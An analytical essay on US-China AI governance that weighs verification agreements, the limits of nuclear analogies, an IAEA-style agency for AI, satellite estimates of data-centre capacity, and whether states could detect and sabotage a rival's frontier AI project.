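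If the secretariat compared inventories only every six months, a country could also start and finish a 100-day run between checks. A developer might divide its work into several smaller runs, or use chips in a third country that hadn't joined the agreement. Even an honest declaration would show how much computing a model needed, but not necessarily what it could do. Satellites and spies might fill some of these gaps without the other country's consent.

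Such an agreement makes most sense if neither country expects a small lead to last. Each then gains from being warned and loses little by warning the other. But if the leading country thinks a secret breakthrough would give it lasting dominance, it has a reason not to join. Daley writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

### The argument over AI arms control

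Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A standard way to reach such a conclusion is to treat the rivalry as a game the two countries play repeatedly.

Suppose that each country gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that cheats while its rival holds back gets 5. If its rival discovers the cheating after a year and both then race, the cheater has gained 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Let w be the value of next year's result compared with this year's. Holding back is the better choice if

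w > (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 50%

If the rival needs two years to discover the cheating, w must exceed about 71%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when countries can detect cheating quickly. But the argument fails if two years of cheating bring permanent dominance, because the rival has no chance to respond. People who disagree about restraint largely disagree about whether that could happen.

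Michaela Dodge, a defence researcher, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, think that China would exploit any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), they argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies cheat. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They add that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this last point.)

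Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with Cold War treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is perhaps an even better example for their case. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. In biology, as in AI, much of the same knowledge and equipment serves both peaceful and military purposes. The INF Treaty is the best evidence on the other side. It put inspectors at the factory gate, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it. But missiles are much easier to count than dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology.

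Their objections are strongest against limits on development, which would hold back the leader most. The objections are weaker against a hotline or a list of reportable incidents, since China can't get far ahead by cheating on either. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expect talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn something about American AI too.

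Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software and cloud access instead of pursuing arms control. That policy doesn't depend on Chinese promises, but it can also be evaded. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and that a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. To enforce the controls, the United States would need to know where the chips are and who is using them. The secretariat in Daley's agreement would need the same information.

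## The case that nuclear precedents mislead AI policy

Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that inspectors can't count AI as they count missiles is part of a wider criticism of comparing AI with the bomb. Many specialists, including some who work on nuclear weapons, think the comparison leads governments to copy institutions that would not work for AI and to join races they could avoid.

### How a model differs from a bomb

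Governments could restrict nuclear technology at a modest cost to the rest of the economy, but equally tight limits on AI would affect nearly every industry. A nuclear weapon has one use, and its owners hope never to need it. Even nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The same AI model may write software, answer customers and help design a drug, and it earns its developer money only if people use it.

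Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. No such step separates a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Nuclear inspectors know to watch enrichment and plutonium extraction, although peaceful and military uses are harder to separate than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium, and India got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

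Governments also have less control over who builds AI. Firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and cheaply remove the safeguards with further training. Many models only one generation behind the best were free to download in 2024.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Christopher LaRoche of Central European University made a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. They wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The nearest thing may be publishing a bomb design. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* printed an outline of how a hydrogen bomb works after the government gave up trying to stop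 it in court. Readers could do little with the outline because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who downloads an AI model needs only computers to run it.

The argument is weaker for models that companies offer only as online services, because the company keeps the weights and can withdraw the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it suspended access to two of its models.

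Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI grows gradually as its performance improves. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but in June 2025 they called it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". That possibility is harder to dismiss since leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research.

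### No AI Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI disaster has shown people the danger so clearly, and perhaps none will. In a paper for a roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda suggested that AI might spread like electricity or aviation, with effects that build up over a long period.

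Even a sudden AI breakthrough could go unnoticed. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had caused them. Well after 1949, President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no radioactive traces, and its developer might keep it secret.

Agreement on AI is harder because AI has caused no catastrophe like Hiroshima, but even Hiroshima did not lead to quick agreement on nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan for international control failed, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force only in 1970. Fear of the bomb led governments to negotiate, but they still had to find terms that suited them.

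### Sole authority and everyday safety

Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy.

On command and control, Gibbons compares the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These executives can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful here because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

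However, a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. A president warned of an attack has minutes to respond, but a company planning a release usually has weeks in which a board or regulator could object. A second decision-maker may therefore be more useful at an AI company.

Safety also means something different for a product in daily use. Nuclear safety devices keep a weapon inert until a proper order arrives, and that order may never come. An AI model must help millions of people every day while refusing a few of them, so the always/never requirement applies to every request. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the filter lets through one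 dangerous request and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. The company is under constant pressure to loosen the filter because it hears from the customers it blocked but may never learn about the dangerous request it missed.

### How talk of a Manhattan Project can feed a race

Gibbons lists several official uses of the Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged the government to race for advanced AI with a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which Wright's department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win.

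The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared, mistakenly, that Germany would get the bomb first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, but the project continued and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan.

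A simple calculation shows how such a fear can make itself true. Suppose that a government would lose 100 if a rival built powerful AI alone, and that racing would prevent this loss but cost 20 in money and accidents. If q is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is racing, it should race when

q × 100 > 20

or when q is above 20%. If Washington and Beijing both put the chance at 10%, neither races. If a speech about a new Manhattan Project raises Beijing's estimate to 30%, China starts racing. Once American intelligence notices, the United States has good reason to race too, although neither government wanted to at first. Schelling's householder and burglar face the same problem.

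Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, similarly warns that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition and encourage unsafe development. But nobody has measured how much the language matters. It probably adds to a race that has other causes, since companies were competing hard for commercial reasons before officials adopted the phrase, and governments would have military reasons to compete whatever they called it.

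The nuclear analogy also encourages officials to think of AI as a government project. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, most of it private. Several participants at its roundtable pointed out that the US government can't rely on secrecy and direct control when it isn't the main builder of AI.

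Other critics think the nuclear comparison gives people the wrong picture of the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, warns against treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat like thermonuclear war. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization*, worries that the nuclear comparison is too comforting, because people remember the arms race as something governments managed. The evidence on luck and near misses supports his concern.

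### What the comparison is for

Hatz lists Klyman and Piliero among the critics in a review of the literature, and argues that much of this criticism overlooks how scholars use nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. The review includes studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. It excludes studies that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons.

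These rules probably skew the sample towards studies that favour the comparison, because they exclude any article that rejects the analogy without working through a nuclear case. The 43 studies can show how scholars use nuclear history, but not what share of scholars find it helpful. The studies fall into four areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson or proposal |
|---|---|---|
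| Early development of the technology | Discovery of fission to the first attempts at control | Secrets leak, so safety work can't wait until the last moment |
| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence, Atoms for Peace | Restrict chips for states that refuse to join an agreement, and share AI's benefits with members |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the NPT, arms control treaties | Combine functions from several bodies instead of copying one |
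| Domestic safety regulation | Reactor licensing and liability law | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz identifies three uses of the comparison that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. One is to supply a vocabulary, including deterrence, stability and verification, that helps people say exactly how two situations differ. For example, the distinction between denial and punishment separates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction from mutual assured destruction.

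The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that even with similar security, the leading AI project would be only slightly ahead of its rivals, so it would have little time for safety research if it left that work until the end.

Finally, the early nuclear period widens the range of policies that people will consider. Between 1944 and 1951, serious politicians discussed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that a dramatic new technology can briefly make such proposals politically possible. Most of these proposals failed, but they make it harder to dismiss an ambitious AI proposal as something no government would discuss.

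Hatz and the critics are partly discussing different people's use of nuclear comparisons. Hatz defends careful comparisons by scholars, who mostly reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole. Gibbons and McNamara worry about politicians, who use the phrase anyway. Nuclear terms may lead politicians to overlook differences between AI and nuclear weapons, even if they help researchers notice them.

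The critics also borrow from the Cold War. Klyman and Piliero want rules for behaviour instead of limits on technology, and one of their models is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. They also recommend sharing safety technology with rivals, as the United States did with the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn instead prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that nearly every country uses. They argue that pursuing a nuclear-style agency takes time away from more practical work.

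### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Altman and other OpenAI leaders have called for a similar agency for AI, as have Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of inspection that AI proposals often mix. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material within a country stays civilian, whereas arms control inspectors check that rival states keep their promises to each other. The IAEA's compulsory inspections don't apply to the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, which accept inspections only at sites they offer. Copying this system exactly for AI might therefore exempt the United States and China, the countries where inspection would matter most.

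In other countries, the agency compares each government's records with what inspectors measure. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much weapons-ready material within about a month. It can report a violation but cannot stop one. Iraq hid a bomb programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

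Some of the agency's functions depend on fissile material being scarce and detectable, and advanced chips could partly replace that material.

| Function | Needs scarce, detectable material? | Possible version using chips | Effect of copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for declared stocks | Yes | A register of advanced chips | The register stays correct while copies spread |
| Detecting diversion in time | Yes | Checks for undeclared training on large clusters | Checks can find new training but may miss a copy in use |
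| Finding secret sites | Yes | Searches for large unregistered clusters | A few servers are much harder to find |
| Rewarding restraint with access | Yes | Chips or cloud services for members | The reward is worth less if good models are free |
| Setting safety standards and training staff | No | Chips not needed | Standards could also cover the protection of weights |
| Reporting violations to governments | Only for reliable evidence | Evidence from chip records | It may be unclear who used a copy |

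The comparison between chips and uranium has a sound basis, because both are physical products of a difficult industrial process with few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Mauricio Baker, another author in Hatz's review, argues that inspectors could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early.

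But chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect, and smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China despite American controls. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up. Panda adds that physics largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nothing similar fixes how much computing a dangerous model needs. Performing 10^26 operations, the threshold discussed earlier, would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If better methods cut the computing needed for an equally capable model by two-thirds every year, about 3,200 chips would be enough after two years and about 1,100 after three. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more sites.

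Chips have one advantage over plutonium for an inspector, because a hidden stock of them becomes less useful within a few years as newer chips come out, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A country relying on hidden chips after losing its supply of new ones would therefore fall behind sooner than a country with a secret store of plutonium.

Copied weights are a more serious problem for the substitution. Suppose those 29,000 chips train a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a server with about eight advanced chips could run a copy. A register designed to detect clusters of 29,000 chips would be very unlikely to detect that server.

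Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a model someone could run. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one copy, whereas a state that wants to run thousands of AI researchers needs many chips. An agency that monitored chips could therefore help more against a bid for dominance than against misuse. Preventing misuse would depend more on securing model weights and deciding which models developers may publish.

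Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that governments could create a complete AI counterpart to the nuclear nonproliferation system. They thought it more realistic to start with narrow agreements, voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, so better chip monitoring would not be enough unless governments were willing to accept it.

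### A rule for judging a precedent

To judge whether a nuclear measure would work for AI, it is better to name the mechanism that made it work in the nuclear case, state the condition it needed, and check whether AI meets that condition than to list similarities and differences between AI and the bomb, because such a list doesn't show whether the measure would work.

Nuclear accounting compares records with stocks, so it detects misuse only when material is missing from the stock. The same method could detect diverted chips if inspectors can count chips accurately, but not copied model weights, because the developer still has the original. An AI agency could therefore use this method to monitor chips but would need another way to protect models.

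A hotline lets a country explain itself to a rival before the rival acts. It works only if the rival answers and has some reason to believe the explanation. Neither condition depends on nuclear materials, so the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is a weak argument against a hotline. China's refusal to take American calls in 2023 is a much stronger one, because it shows that a rival may not answer.

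The rule applies to nuclear failures as well. The Baruch Plan is a warning for any AI agreement that, like the plan, would let the leading country keep its advantage while its rivals accepted inspection. It is much less relevant to an agreement in which both sides accept inspection at the same time.

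## Whether a rival's AI project can be seen and stopped without its consent

The threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter a state only if its rivals seem able to find its project, recognise in time that it is becoming dangerous, and disable it for long enough to matter. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all three succeed only 51% of the time. In one earlier example, sabotage had to succeed 91% of the time to deter a state from racing, so each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

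### What satellites and permits reveal

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rival with satellites can therefore learn about a new site long before anyone trains a model there.

Epoch AI, a research group, identifies AI data centres and estimates their power capacity mostly from public sources. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, which shows roughly how much power its computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each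 and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Estimates are usually less precise, and the group expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power capacity about 80% of the time. It once got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above one cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that three of the four were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to infer that these three held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90% range is 36,000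 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Comparing power alone would overstate Horinger's relative capacity. Its four buildings have about 30% of the 946 megawatts that Colossus 2 was estimated to have in September 2026, but Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt.

These figures give a rough idea of how fast a site could train a model. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold used earlier, would take 29,000 chips of roughly H100 speed about 100 days. Horinger could finish it in about 36 days, or anywhere from 21 to 80 given the range, and Colossus 2 could finish it in less than three days. But the images would also show vapour and moving fans if the chips were answering customers' questions instead of training a model.

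Chip production figures help check estimates of a country's total computing capacity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. If that is right, American analysts can be fairly confident that China has no hidden site on the scale of Colossus 2 filled with Huawei chips, but Huawei's figures would not include smuggled or rented Nvidia chips.

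### What the images miss

Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It began with only 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Many of the missing sites use less than 100 megawatts each but could add up to a lot of computing. Some large buildings also lack obvious outside cooling. A standard Amazon data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any visible fans. Intelligence agencies presumably miss less, because they have better satellites than a research group, as well as spies and intercepted messages.

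Even a perfect image of a building often doesn't show who is using it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the details are often secret. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's public account of its work doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for other groups to repeat.

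The more serious gap is that AI can also improve without new data centres. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computing needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the same result needed about one forty-fourth as much computing as in 2019. The experiments were small and the gains may differ for frontier models, but none of this progress would change how a data centre looks from above.

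In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek credited better algorithms for part of its success.

Companies also keep their best models private for a time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record OpenAI published in November 2026 includes an unreleased internal model well ahead of its latest public one. Outsiders know how far ahead that model was because OpenAI chose to publish the figure.

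### Arnold's critique and the reply to it

In an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that MAIM depends on better observation than states can achieve. He mainly objects that chips, computing and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, and he would also monitor algorithms, model architectures, data methods, talent and energy. He also expects progress to come in bursts too quick for spies to report in time. AI development is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and several in allied countries, many of which have more than one site.

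Spying can make matters worse, because an agent placed in a laboratory to find out whether its work is dangerous could also steal that work, and the victim can't easily tell which the agent was sent to do. A state might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced and so less likely to be sabotaged. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States for now, because American companies have lax security and work in an open society. American analysts, however, can download and study many leading Chinese models.

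He worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might overlook a new architecture that put China far ahead. False alarms are a particular problem when most projects are harmless. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects and one is dangerous. If intelligence analysts flag a dangerous project 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, they will flag an average of 0.8 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. About 70% of the flagged projects will be harmless, and the analysts will still have a one-in-five chance of missing the dangerous one.

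Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold in September 2025. Their main argument, described earlier, was that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They thought a hidden and heavily protected race would be worse, because rivals would panic about what they couldn't see. They also argued that inspections would let states set red lines earlier and leave a wider margin for error.

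The reply is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is a much weaker argument that the threat would work, because a state that can't tell which project is dangerous can't reliably stop it. Inspections need the other side's agreement, so they can't help a saboteur who has to act without it.

### Judging how close a project is

A government that has found a project must still judge whether it is months or years from a dangerous threshold. The best public evidence on the pace of a frontier project is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent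 enough to justify it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for each token (a word or part of one) in a long text, and the score is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A lower score is better. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that was not in the models' training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

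METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fitted two straight lines to the scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Suppose a rival regards 0.70 as the danger line and learns that a project has reached 0.76. The time left is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

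0.06 / 0.022 = 2.7 years

0.06 / 0.156 = 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

If a state's information about a rival's AI project is three months old and the state needs two more months to decide and prepare, it has more than two years to spare at the old speed but is already too late at the new one. Old information also becomes less accurate as progress speeds up. In six months, a model's score would improve by about 0.01 at the old speed and by nearly 0.08 at the new speed, and the larger gain is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

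Construction gives little warning when a developer already has a data centre. Building one takes about two years, but the developer could then finish its project in less than a quarter of that time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, puts the usual outside estimate for the largest training runs at three to four months, so a saboteur who wanted to interrupt one would have to notice it almost as soon as it started.

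### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

The new speed may not last. gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, using computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. On this reading, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it will flatten once the company has done so. A few more models should help settle the matter, since after another year the two speeds predict scores that differ by more than 0.13.

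The measurements might also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, but he notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and that the chart may not correct for this. For the same reason, a spy who stole a Chinese laboratory's loss figures could not compare them directly with OpenAI's. The spy would mainly learn how quickly that laboratory was improving on its own earlier models.

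Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a rival watching only loss would have missed that its models had become far more capable.

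Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived, during that flat period, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and listed as one drawback of using loss to set limits that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

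Direct tests of a model would be more informative, but they require access to it, and they are becoming less conclusive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models that anyone can test, whereas an intelligence agency judging an unreleased foreign model would have to rely on stolen documents, overheard conversations and what its agents had seen.

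So the acceleration might end soon, but warning would still be unreliable. A burst of pretraining or reinforcement learning could surprise a saboteur, and only the pretraining would show up in loss.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, so attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest evidence of what such sabotage might achieve.

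| Attack | Delay | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor but expanded a secret programme | The UN Security Council condemned Israel; Iraq did not strike back at the time |
| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Syria denied having a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2009–10 | Estimates range from almost none to about two years | Iran repaired the damage and built up its own cyber forces |
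| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Estimates range from a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| The United States and Israel attack Iran again, from February 2026 | No agreed estimate | Iran attacked Israel and Gulf states and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz |

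Both sides of the argument cite Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in a single raid before it had started operating, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit himself to a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered the scale of that programme only after the 1991 war.

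Israel's bombing of Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Syria had only one reactor, built with North Korean help, and no obvious way to replace it. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government avoid the humiliation of having to respond. The case also shows that a building's purpose can be hard to identify from above. The Syrians had covered the reactor with a plain outer shell and cooled it with river water, so it needed no cooling tower. Satellites had photographed the site for years, but American officials became confident of its purpose only after they obtained pictures taken inside.

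The attackers behind Stuxnet had enough inside knowledge to make centrifuges break while the control room's instruments showed normal readings. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 machines and kept enriching uranium. American officials later blamed Iran for a wave of cyberattacks on American banks. For a time, however, Iranian engineers apparently thought their equipment was faulty, so the attack could not have served as a warning to their government to stop.

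The 2025 strikes were much more destructive, but estimates of the delay they caused still varied widely. An early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and afterwards inspectors could not confirm where it was. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, before the Pentagon's estimated delay had passed. The second war also hit many non-nuclear targets, so its effect on the nuclear programme is hard to separate from its other effects.

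In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept substantial harm to their own interests. This supports the claim that governments will seriously consider sabotaging a foreign AI project if they come to see it as a grave danger.

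In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether attacks on nuclear programmes worked, using cases up to 2007. Some attacks delayed the target's programme, but the evidence of success is limited. Most took place during existing wars, when the attacker ran little risk of starting one.

This record probably makes sabotage look easier than it would be between the United States and China. Attackers choose targets they expect to destroy with consequences they can accept, and decide against attacking others, as both superpowers did with China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. None of the targets in the table could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

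### Scattered chips, buried sites and copied weights

An AI project is easier to spread out than a reactor. Syria's whole nuclear programme depended on one building. But Cottier and Bye estimate that about 11% of all Huawei 910C chips sold had gone to the Horinger site, so destroying it would leave China with nearly nine-tenths of them.

Suppose a developer has ten equal sites and is about to start a 100-day training run that uses all of them. A rival disables six for a year. If the developer can run the job on the remaining four without losing efficiency, it will take 250 days, a delay of five months. If all the chips had been at one site, the delay might have been close to the two years it takes to build a new one, unless the developer could rent chips elsewhere. But training across distant sites is slower even without an attack, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

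Burying a data centre is less promising. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and the United States attacked it with its heaviest conventional bombs. Centrifuges need relatively little electricity, but an underground data centre using hundreds of megawatts would have to release its heat at the surface, where the cooling equipment would be visible and exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right on this point as long as frontier training needs so much power. If better methods sharply reduce that need, smaller sites will be easier to bury and harder to find.

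Like Iran's missing uranium, copied weights can survive an attack on the site that produced them. If a developer has finished training and keeps copies elsewhere, destroying the data centre delays its next model but leaves it with the current one. If the attack comes halfway through training, a developer with weekly backups at another site would lose at most seven days of training, plus the time needed to find other chips. Sabotage therefore achieves most before training ends, which is also when outsiders know least about what the model will be able to do. After that, destroying chips could still slow an intelligence recursion, because running thousands of AI researchers at once takes a great many chips.

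Faster progress makes a short delay worth more to a saboteur but leaves less time to impose it. If a six-month delay sets a project back by only 0.01 in loss, it may not be worth risking a war for. At the 2026 speed, the same delay sets the project back by nearly 0.08, and a rival that kept advancing in the meantime could gain a large lead.

### Evidence that would change the assessment

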